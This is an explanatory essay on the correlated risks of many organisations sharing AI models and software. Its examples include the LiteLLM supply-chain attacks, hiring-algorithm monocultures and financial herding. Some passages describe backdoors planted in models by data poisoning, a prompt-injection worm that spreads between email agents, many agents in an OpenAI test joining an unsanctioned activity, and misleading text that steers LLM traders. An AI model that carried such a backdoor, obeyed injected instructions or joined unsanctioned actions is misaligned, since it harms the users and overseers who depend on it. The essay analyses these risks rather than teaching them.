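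The table compares the two attacks, using times for October from Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads of malicious versions | over 119,000 | about 49,000 |
| Downloads as a share of the normal rate | 46% | 21% |
| Official Docker image | clean | malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |
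| Organisations confirming a breach | Mercor, the first to do so | none by 26 October |

The fall from 46% to 21% may mean that more customers had pinned their versions, though the two download counts come from different organisations. In October the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within four and a half hours to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin reports that this matches a known crime in which thieves run AI services at their victims' expense.

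Shared gateways also fail without an attacker. From 4 to 10 July, two versions of LiteLLM stopped Anthropic's Claude Code from reusing text it had already processed, when customers ran it through one of Amazon's services. The answers were still correct, so nothing appeared to be broken, but according to LiteLLM, the customers who reported the fault were spending two to three times as much per day.

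### Flaws that fine-tuned models inherit

Many products use a fine-tuned foundation model, one trained further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights to reduce its errors on those examples. If none of the examples exposes a flaw in the base model, fine-tuning doesn't push the weights towards correcting it.

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 claims from American customers, and the base model confuses day and month when the day comes first. Americans write the month first, so the problem never shows up in the insurer's examples. The fine-tuned model may handle American claims very well and still misread dates on British ones. Every other company that fine-tuned the same base model on American documents could have the same problem, even if their products are very different.

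A deliberate flaw, such as a backdoor, is harder to find than an accidental one. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Someone can plant one by poisoning the training data with documents that teach the model the behaviour. A company that fine-tunes the model will probably never use the trigger, so its training will not remove the backdoor and its tests will not find it.

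In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the same is true of today's much larger models, collecting more training data does not weaken the attack. Rival developers' training data overlap, so the same documents could also reach several of them. Some attacks on finished models also work on other models.

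The number of separate models customers rely on should therefore be counted by base model. If 200 products come from four base models, M in the variance formula is at most four for flaws in those models. Repair is also slower than it seems, because when a developer corrects a base model, the versions customers have already fine-tuned stay unchanged until someone repeats the fine-tuning.

### Whether copies succeed or fail together

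In a 2020 essay, *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applied similar reasoning to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a developer has good reason to run many copies of one model instead of training several different ones. Competitors are likely to imitate whatever method worked. Most advanced systems would then be copies or near-copies, so they would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned.

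If Hubinger is right, aligning the first advanced systems is critical, because those that follow will probably share their faults. People could not count on well-behaved systems to restrain badly behaved ones. But a developer that aligned one model would also have aligned all its copies.

Whether relying on one model is better or worse than using a variety depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose each separately trained design has a 90% chance of being aligned.

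- If everyone uses one design, there is a 10% chance that every system is misaligned.
- If people use ten independent designs equally, there is a 65% chance that at least one is misaligned, but only about a 0.2% chance that half or more are.

Variety raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 65% if one misaligned design is enough to cause it. Schneier's objection that an attacker can target the weakest part of a mixed network applies in this case. The usual argument for diversification applies when the aligned systems can contain a minority of misaligned ones, because variety then nearly eliminates the risk.

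The monoculture argument is weaker across the whole market than within one developer's products, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their leading models separately. Copies of one model can also behave differently, since they receive different instructions and do different work. The best evidence so far suggests that copies often, but not always, go wrong together. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test had joined the same unsanctioned activity.

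### Repairing everyone at once

OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and users didn't have to do anything, unlike the owners of the unpatched computers that Slammer infected.

Suppose a fault exposes 1,000 customers and the supplier takes three days to find it. If the supplier can then repair every copy within a day, total exposure is at most 4,000 customer-days. If customers must install the repair themselves, and half of those still exposed do so every 30 days, they wait another 43 days on average and total exposure is about 46,000 customer-days. In this example, central repair cuts exposure by about nine-tenths.

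Updates can spread faults as well as repair them. OpenAI's faulty update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, by the same route as the repair, and CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update also came from a trusted supplier. About half of LiteLLM's installations in March avoided the malware because their owners did not take updates automatically. Central control also makes it easy to withdraw a model, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June 2026.

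One compromise is to wait briefly before accepting updates. PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", in which an installer ignores any version released in, say, the last three days. Both malicious releases of LiteLLM were gone from PyPI within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked them. Cooldowns also delay security patches, so PyPI advises pairing them with a scanner that spots urgent patches and lets them through.

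If everyone waited to update, fewer people would use new versions and notice problems. PyPI relies partly on researchers who scan new releases, and they would still find some malware during the delay. But PyPI also received 13 reports from concerned users in March. Scanning would help less with a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which passed the tests and became clear only after very many people had used the model.

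OpenAI could also act quickly because it had a sound earlier version to restore. If a flaw, such as a backdoor from poisoned documents, has been in a model since its original training, there may be no clean version to restore. The developer then has to retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, as Anthropic did with the new classifier for Fable 5.

Open-weight models cannot be repaired centrally, because the developer cannot recall or change downloaded copies. When it publishes a corrected version, each host has to install it, and each company that fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning. These users are in much the same position as the owners of Windows computers in 2003. Running their own copies would have protected them from an order like the one in June, but it also makes them responsible for their own repairs.

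Even a quick repair does not undo harm already done. Removing the malicious versions of LiteLLM from PyPI did not recover the stolen passwords, and affected companies had to replace every password the malware could have reached. Similarly, restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not reverse decisions people had already made on the flattering version's advice.

### Whether faults spread from customer to customer

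Neither the GPT-4o update nor the LiteLLM malware spread from one customer's model to another's like a worm, and no such outbreak between companies appears to have occurred. A hosted model's weights normally stay the same while it answers requests, so one customer's conversation does not change the model another customer uses.

Customers can still affect one another through training. The new reward in GPT-4o's update was based on users' ratings, so people who pressed the thumbs-up button helped change the answers everyone received. This influence spreads much more slowly than a worm, because the developer has to train and release a new version first.

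Faults can spread faster through text than through a developer's update. An AI agent that reads and sends email might follow instructions hidden in a message, including an instruction to forward the message to other agents. Researchers have built worms of this kind in test systems. These worms could spread without a developer's update, and they could pass between agents that use different developers' models if the same text worked on each.

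Attackers have already used stolen credentials to spread from victim to victim in the software around the models. The attackers used keys stolen through Trivy to get into LiteLLM's release process, and PyPI warns that keys stolen from programmers can be used to corrupt more packages, whose users then lose their keys too. On 27 March the attackers added malware to Telnyx, another Python library. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the campaign to CanisterWorm, a worm that had infected npm, a public store of JavaScript code. The LiteLLM malware could also spread through a victim's network of servers, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

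The March attack on LiteLLM was a cascade failure of the kind that Geer and colleagues feared. LiteLLM's maintainers then began running security scans and publishing releases in separate environments, so that a corrupted scanner could not reach the publishing passwords.

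## Employers screening with the same model

The GPT-4o update and the LiteLLM malware did harm because something had gone wrong, but a shared model can also leave its users worse off when it works as intended. Researchers have studied this most closely in hiring, where many employers use software to sort applications before anyone reads them.

### Two firms and one algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each have one vacancy and hire from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate would be worth the same to either firm, but neither firm knows how much. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement, which is independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same ranking to every firm. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either firm's judgement. The firms choose in random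 order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

Suppose there are three candidates. A would earn a firm $200 a day, B $100 and C nothing. One of the two ways in which Kleinberg and Raghavan describe an imperfect ranking, the Mallows model, gives each possible ranking the probability

φ⁻ᵈ / Z

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 2, each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, so the correct order has a probability of 8/21 and its exact reverse 1/21. Let φ be 2 for each firm's own judgement and 2.2 for the algorithm. A firm's own judgement then puts A first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average amount a new employee earns the firm per day.

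| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | $124.15 | $122.71 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $128.15 | $123.88 |

Each firm earns more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it and earn $123.88 each, which is less than the $124.15 they would have earned if the algorithm did not exist.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the algorithm, the first hire is worth $147.76 on average, compared with $142.86 when both use their own judgement. But the second hire is worth only $100, compared with $105.44. If the shared ranking wrongly puts C at the top, the second firm has to rely on the same mistaken ranking, whereas a firm using its own judgement reassesses the candidates its rival passed over.

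The loss in this example is small and occurs only when the algorithm puts A first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better to rely on its own judgement. Above it, the algorithm is good enough that both firms gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in another three-candidate example, and one of about 0.2% with three firms and four candidates. They also found patterns of error for which sharing makes no difference, and one case with 15 candidates in which the firm hiring second does better to use its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own. They show that a more accurate shared tool can lower the quality of decisions without any fault or shock, but not that it usually does.

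### The correlation that no customer counts

The table also shows a loss that firms have no reason to consider when they adopt the algorithm. If one firm already uses it, the second gains $1.17 a day by adopting it too, but the first loses $4.27 because the two firms now make the same mistakes. The pair would earn the most, $250.86 in total, if exactly one firm used the algorithm, but neither wants to be the one without it. In this example, that remains true until the algorithm ranks the best candidate first about 64% of the time, so the ignored loss occurs over a wider range of accuracy than the one in which both firms do worse than with no algorithm.

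The farms in Belgaid's study of fertiliser advice faced the same conflict, but Belgaid assumed the penalty for making the same errors. Here the penalty arises because two firms compete for the same people. The result therefore applies to AI customers who use a model to choose among things that only one of them can have, such as job candidates or promising drug compounds. A law firm that uses a model to summarise its own clients' contracts is not harmed in this way when another law firm uses the same model, though a fault in the model would still harm both.

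*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that when competing firms share an algorithm, the total value of their hires can improve greatly if they respond to it strategically instead of simply following it. For example, a small company that expects larger ones to pursue the top ten candidates might start with the eleventh.

### Rejected by every employer

An applicant whom one employer misjudges can try another, but if employers all use the same algorithm, its mistake may shut that person out of a whole line of work. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that all the employers were using the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

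Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made this argument in 2022. They hold that such exclusion is a problem even when the people affected do not belong to a disadvantaged group. They suggested making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending, similar to the 50% cap that Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. Suppose ten excellent candidates apply to the same three companies, and each company wrongly rejects two of them. If the companies' mistakes were independent, all three would be expected to reject 0.8% of such candidates. If all three reject the same two people, the share is 20%, and the ratio is 25.

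They then tested whether systems with shared components produce higher ratios. Systems trained on the same data generally did, but the results for foundation models were mixed. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, image classifiers built on one foundation model, CLIP, failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch. They guessed that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers built on it from picking up quirks of the small dataset. Classifiers trained on the output of an unchanged foundation model had more failures in common than classifiers made by retraining the whole model. The experiment shows that systems with a shared base model do not necessarily reject the same people. It does not settle how résumé screeners built on today's models would behave, because it used small models from 2022 or earlier and its image classifiers detected earrings and necklaces.

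Commercial products also fail on some of the same cases. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared three companies' systems on each of eleven datasets of text, images and speech. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On recordings of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed on 12.9%.

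Some of that overlap must come from recordings that are hard for anyone to understand. Toups and colleagues deliberately made no adjustment for difficulty, though they say they could easily label a sample of facial images that all three image systems got wrong. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for their finding that improvements mostly helped people whom another product already served. When one company's system improved, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

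Human experts can be as uniform as models. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' successes and failures on photographs of skin disease coincided even more than the models' did. Unlike the dermatologists, the models agreed with one another more on darker skin than on lighter skin.

None of these datasets involved job applications, but Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market using the résumé ratings from their study of shared errors. Each firm had the same job description, used a language model to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If all 20 had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and excluded the other 75%.

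Comparing the models with random choice shows how much they agree, but random choice is a poor standard for hiring. Twenty firms with perfect judgement and the same job description would also interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%. The simulation does not show how many of the excluded 20% deserved an interview, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been poor fits. The exclusion figure also covers only interviews, while the strongest replies to the argument concern who ends up with a job.

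### The same number of jobs

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that if employers have a fixed number of vacancies and fill them all, a shared algorithm affects only which people go without a job, not how many. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a whole market, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so 30 went without however the firms ranked them. Bommasani and colleagues had conceded in 2022 that when candidates outnumber openings, some people must be rejected everywhere.

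Hedden and Raghavan develop this reply into a general defence. (Raghavan is also a co-author of the two-firm model.) They argue that rejection by one firm does not imply rejection by all, even when every firm ranks applicants in the same order. Once one firm hires the top applicant, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice.

In one example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, with one firm choosing after the other. If the firms share an algorithm and we know nothing about how it works, all six possible rankings are equally likely. C misses out only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six.

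If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C can miss out in two ways.

- Firm 1 hires A, which happens in 2 of its 6 rankings, and Firm 2 ranks B above C, which happens in 3 of its 6. That makes 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 hires B, again in 2 of its rankings, and Firm 2 ranks A above C, in 3. That makes another 6.

C therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, the same one-third chance as before. C doesn't have to be ranked last by both algorithms to miss out, because this can happen even when C comes second on both lists.

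The equal odds depend on knowing nothing about the algorithms. If each available algorithm ranks a different disadvantaged group last, sharing one is certain to shut out a whole group, while using a mixture may not. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but note that if no algorithm ranks an entire group last, a shared one cannot leave a whole group jobless, while a mixture still can.

A shared algorithm might also leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm updates its rankings as people gain experience, and that a mix of algorithms may respond less to such changes. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is jobless again. The example shows that using different algorithms does not guarantee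 turnover, but it gives little indication of how often a real shared algorithm would change its ranking of someone like Behm, whose condition may last for years.

The fixed number of jobs also means a shared algorithm has some benefits for applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, when firms share an algorithm, anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm and can take the job they like best. Shared algorithms also reduce the advantage of applying widely, which tends to favour richer people. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used one model.

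Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing where openings are scarce, and they extend it to lending and college places. It does not apply to most of the systems that Toups and colleagues tested. If every bank's telephone service used the same speech recogniser and it could not understand a certain accent, people with that accent could not use telephone banking at any bank, and nobody else would gain access as a result. Such exclusion harms society as a whole and also distributes opportunities unfairly.

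### Pooling what the firms know

Hedden and Raghavan concede that separate judgements can pick better people overall. In Peng and Garg's model, each firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error, and all firms end up with the same cutoff for making an offer. With a shared algorithm each applicant has one score, so a single unlucky error can exclude a strong candidate from every firm. With separate judgements an applicant needs to clear the cutoff at only one firm. The cutoff must then be higher, or more people would get offers than there are jobs, and a weak candidate is unlikely to clear it even with 25 firms scoring them. As the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants.

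Separate judgements help only if very large errors are rare. If they are common, an applicant's highest score is mostly luck, and Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof by Peng and Garg that separate judgements are then no better than a lottery. The theoretical model also assumes independent errors, whereas recruiters share prejudices and hiring algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Kim and colleagues' simulation includes both effects. Among the markets where firms used language models, hires were worst when every firm used the same model. They were best when each firm used one of the newest models from five companies, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Accuracy mattered more than variety there, as it did when Chen combined models by voting.

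Hedden and Raghavan propose to get the benefit of variety by combining the separate algorithms into an ensemble, which gives each candidate the average of the algorithms' scores. If 25 firms each estimate a candidate's value with an independent error of typical size 0.5, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 0.1. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble produced the best hires, separate algorithms came a close second, and one ordinary shared algorithm was further behind. But someone would have to pay for all 25 assessments of every candidate, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

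One paper argues that the best objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may conclude that the person is weak and stop showing the profile to anyone. With separate platforms, another might still give that person a chance. In the paper's simulations of 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms learned more about which candidates were good than a single ordinary algorithm did, while an ensemble did about as well as the separate ones. Real platforms also show some candidates whose quality is uncertain in order to learn about them, which weakens the objection.

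Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on how much hiring quality firms can lose by each choosing its own tool. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The price of anarchy is the total value of the hires under the best possible choice of tools, divided by the total when each firm chooses for itself and no firm would gain by switching. It is never more than 2, for any number of firms and ranking tools, if every tool is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. In the two-firm example above, it is $250.86 divided by $247.76, or about 1.01.

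Kleinberg and colleagues find the bound reassuring, but a limit of 2 still allows firms to lose half the achievable value, and they construct a case where the loss comes arbitrarily close to that. It has one outstanding candidate and one nearly as good, hidden among many of no value to the firms. Every firm uses the tool that always finds the outstanding candidate, even though a different tool would find both. One firm hires the outstanding candidate, and the others almost certainly hire nobody of value.

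Biased tools weaken the guarantee. If a tool may be only 80% as likely to rank two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, the bound rises to 1 + 1/0.8², or about 2.6. With no limit on how bad the tools are, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The proof also assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for employees who cost more than they produce, and then a shared algorithm can turn a net gain into a net loss.

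These concerns are about quality and fairness, not fragility. A firm that hires a slightly worse accountant keeps running, and so do its rivals. Many employers would fail together only if something went wrong with the tool they share. An outage would do limited harm, because most employers can put off hiring for a few days. A faulty update could be worse. If it marked down everyone with a foreign degree, every client would reject those people in the same week. Each client would still interview its usual number of candidates, so the fault might go unnoticed for months. Combining several models protects against errors in any one of them, but not against a fault in the software that combines them, which would affect every employer at once.

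### How many employers share a model

The best evidence of employers sharing screening software comes from one vendor, pymetrics, which screens applicants by how they play a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. On average the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those without a person considering them.

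Employers rarely used exactly the same model. Of the vendor's 555 models, 42 served more than one employer. Only 142 of the 12,090 possible pairs among 156 employers, or 1.2%, had a model in common. Very few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

Rejections still tended to fall on the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among applicants to ten positions, 4% got none. If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. One likely reason is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so models for different employers used the same record of a person's play. Using a separate model for each employer gives less protection when all the models use the same information about the applicant.

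Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra uniformity may be distinctive of screening by one vendor, because rejections by different employers were statistically independent in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. They designed the applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, which weakens the comparison. Able applicants would do better with most employers even if every employer judged separately. People who keep getting rejected also keep applying, which raises the rejection rate among those with many applications.

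A simulation on the same data avoids the problem of who keeps applying. Pymetrics scored 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. No applicant failed with all of them, and the least successful still got recommendations from 52. Bommasani and colleagues then limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought. Under that limit, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

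The records also help test Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that discrimination is easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. American regulators check whether any racial group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all of pymetrics's positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes that test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and that those positions had received 26% of all Black applicants' applications. Having one vendor makes an audit easier, but the audit has to check each position separately.

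Less is known about the rest of the market. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from another vendor, HireVue, in May 2023, but the pymetrics records show that a vendor's customers may seldom share a model. Pymetrics trained each client's models on the game play of at least 50 of that client's current employees in the role, so the models differed between clients. Its records also end a month after the launch of ChatGPT, so they do not cover employers who give résumés to a foundation model. Two employers who send the same résumé to the same foundation model may differ only in the job description and instructions they send with it.

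## Banks and traders relying on the same models

Investment funds that make the same mistake can damage each other's finances, unlike employers that misjudge the same applicant. When one fund sells an asset, the price falls, so the other's remaining holdings of it lose value. A shared error in finance could therefore become a cascading failure.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes two main ways firms could fail together by using similar AI. In herding, firms use similar models to interpret the same information, take the same positions and sell at the same time. In a supplier failure, firms that depend on one AI provider all lose its service at once.

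At a workshop run by Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, participants thought the two risks compound each other, because Canadian financial firms depend on a few suppliers and those suppliers may train their models on similar data.

### How a fire sale spreads

In a fire sale, investors have to sell quickly at whatever price they can get, usually because they have invested borrowed money, a practice called leverage. Suppose a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy clients, buys $1,000 million of government bonds with $100 million of its own money and $900 million of loans. Its lenders require its own money to make up at least 10% of the bonds' value at all times.

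1. Bad news lowers the price of the bonds by 2%. The fund's bonds are now worth $980 million, but it still owes $900 million, so its own money has shrunk to $80 million.
2. With $80 million, the fund may hold only $800 million of bonds, so it has to sell $180 million of them.
3. Nine other funds in the same position also have to sell, and the ten together sell $1.8 billion. If every $3 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by another 0.6%.
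4. That fall cuts each fund's own money to about $75 million, so each has to sell another $43 million of bonds. The price falls by a further 0.14%, which forces more sales, and so on.

With ten funds, the later rounds soon become negligible. With more funds, the damage grows much faster than their number.

| Funds holding the bonds | Fall caused by the news | Fall caused by forced sales | Total fall |
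|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 2% | 7.7% | 9.7% |

In the market with 40 funds, each fund loses about two-thirds of its own money, although the news alone would have cost it a fifth. The rest of the loss comes from the funds selling to meet their lenders' demands. The Bank of England notes that firms may lack the information or the incentive to consider how their actions affect the whole system, which makes forced selling an externality.

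Similar models could make a fire sale worse by leading more funds to buy the same bonds and by removing the buyers who normally end the selling. Prices stop falling when someone decides that the bonds have become cheap. If potential buyers use the same models as the sellers, fewer of them will buy, and each sale will lower the price further. If $1.5 billion of sales were enough to lower the price by 1%, 20 funds would cause the same 9.7% fall as 40 funds do in the table.

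Fire sales can happen without AI, and the leverage they require is already present. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing to invest in shares. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, warned of fire sales by hedge funds that buy government bonds with short-term loans, according to The Next Web (2026).

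In most other uses of AI, nothing like a market price carries one user's error to the next. If one hospital's model misreads a scan, the next hospital's scans are no harder to read. Funds need no connection to each other except the price they all face, so nothing like a firewall can stop a fire sale.

### Slow errors and sudden outages

Lenders can also make the same mistake for years before anyone notices. The Bank of England gives the example of many firms building on the same open-source model component or data library. If it contains an unknown bias, they may all underestimate the risk of the same kind of loan. When borrowers stop repaying, several large banks take losses together and lend less to everyone else. The Bank compares this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. That comparison is closer than Mark Carney's between 2008 and the withdrawal of Fable 5,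 because the withdrawal caused no hidden losses.

The Bank warns that if banks used models from outside suppliers to run services for customers, the failure of one or several widely used models could leave many banks unable to make urgent payments. A company that does not receive its money may then be unable to pay others, so a supplier's failure can spread through the financial system.

In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum of financial firms, technology companies and academics, discussed how fast problems from relying on the same models might develop. One working group thought an outage could spread disruption within minutes, while shared errors might build up gradually and become visible only when someone compared firms with one another (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). These are members' opinions and not the Bank's policy, but the point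 about comparison is sound, because a bank can check whether its own loans are going bad but not whether its rivals are making the same misjudgement.

### What the authorities have concluded

In April 2025 the Bank of England regarded AI-driven herding as a plausible future risk. It thought traders already used established machine-learning techniques widely, but autonomous AI traders did not yet appear to be in widespread use. It also thought AI could help, because better risk management might leave fewer funds exposed to a fall in prices, and portfolios tailored to each client might make investors' holdings less alike. The Bank decided to monitor the risk before considering further measures.

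The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities but cannot make binding rules, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* in October 2025. The report found little empirical evidence so far that AI makes investors' trades similar enough to affect markets. This is only mildly reassuring, because few of the 28 national authorities and other bodies that answered the Board's survey collected any data on the subject, and the Board says that no direct measure exists yet. It suggests counting how many firms use each popular model as a rough substitute.

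The Board cites one sign that shared models already affect trading. In a working paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. If enough investors used ChatGPT for its outages to show up in market data, they might also have been receiving similar advice while it was working.

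The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, listed the features of AI most likely to worsen systemic risk. Its list puts the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the small number of providers second and the use of similar models third (ESRB, 2025).

In June 2026 the BIS argued in *Progress and peril*, a chapter of its annual report, that supervisors must be able to see how market participants use AI so that they can detect herding, shared exposures and collusion between algorithms. It also wanted rules on cyber resilience to reflect the financial system's reliance on a few technology providers.

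In April 2026 Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was using simulations to study AI risks, including herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, and Breeden rejected the charge.

The most urgent official warning since then has been about shared suppliers. On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using the most advanced AI were the most immediate concern, especially because so many firms use the same few technology providers. The blogger elmerdata points out in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* that Bailey did not call AI trading a threat to stability or announce new rules. He did ask firms to prepare for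 disruption that hits many of them at once, which a firm cannot do properly by planning only for its own outages.

### How many firms share a supplier

The most detailed public figures, summarised by the Financial Stability Board, come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The survey asked firms to name their main suppliers of models, and the top three made up 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022. Outside suppliers had implemented 33% of the firms' AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. Cloud computing was more concentrated, with three companies accounting for about three-quarters of use.

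In 2024, the firms rated only 16% of the applications that outsiders had implemented, and 12% of those using foundation models, as highly important to their business, so an outage would have been more of an inconvenience than a threat. But firms have adopted AI quickly since then, so these ratings probably understate how much they would lose in an outage today.

The Cambridge survey is newer and points to greater concentration, but it is international and includes AI vendors and regulators, so it does not show how much the British figure has changed. The Bank of England's consortium also reported an informal survey of members' professional contacts, which suggested that firms had few alternatives to their suppliers of models and computing power and relied increasingly on software hosted by vendors. The Bank's minutes give no numbers from this informal survey.

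Neither large survey measures how much would fail together, because a tool that drafts emails and a model that prices loans each count as one application. Firms also classify their models inconsistently. The Financial Stability Board found that some call a bought model their own once they have modified it, while others still list it as the supplier's. Two firms with the same model may use it for unrelated work or trade in opposite directions. Estimating the risk of a fire sale would require data on what firms hold, how much they have borrowed and how much models influence their trades.

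### Simulated markets with AI traders

In September 2026, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reported experiments that used large language models, the kind of foundation model behind chatbots, as traders. Seven models each chose trades in 64 scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap, then measured how similar the remaining parts were across all 21 pairs of models.

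Pairs of more capable models traded more alike, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The variance of the remaining trades was 0.021 for a single model and would be 0.010 for the average of infinitely many. Adding models could therefore remove only about half of the variance because their trades were correlated, just as correlated failures limited the benefit of diversification among the 1,000 firms.

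Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of this finding. Some of the similarity may also be sensible. Two good traders who read the same analyst's opinion would both react to it, and the method counts that reaction as part of the correlation.

The researchers then simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of a single language model, and the rest placed random orders. The paper does not state how many traders took part. The main measure of instability was the average distance between the asset's price and its true value.

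When the models received accurate information, adding more of them always brought the price closer to the true value. They bought when the asset was cheap and sold when it was expensive, so their similar behaviour helped correct the price.

The result reversed when every trader read the same eight misleading comments in each round. The comments claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one. If the displayed value was $120 and the price was $100, a trader who believed the comments would value the asset at less than $100 and sell it, although it was worth $120. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

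The three models used in the markets can be compared by their scores on the MMLU-Pro test.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Average pricing error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction when misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | $2.10 | 42% |

(The account of the misled markets calls the Google model Gemini 2.0 Flash, without "Lite".)

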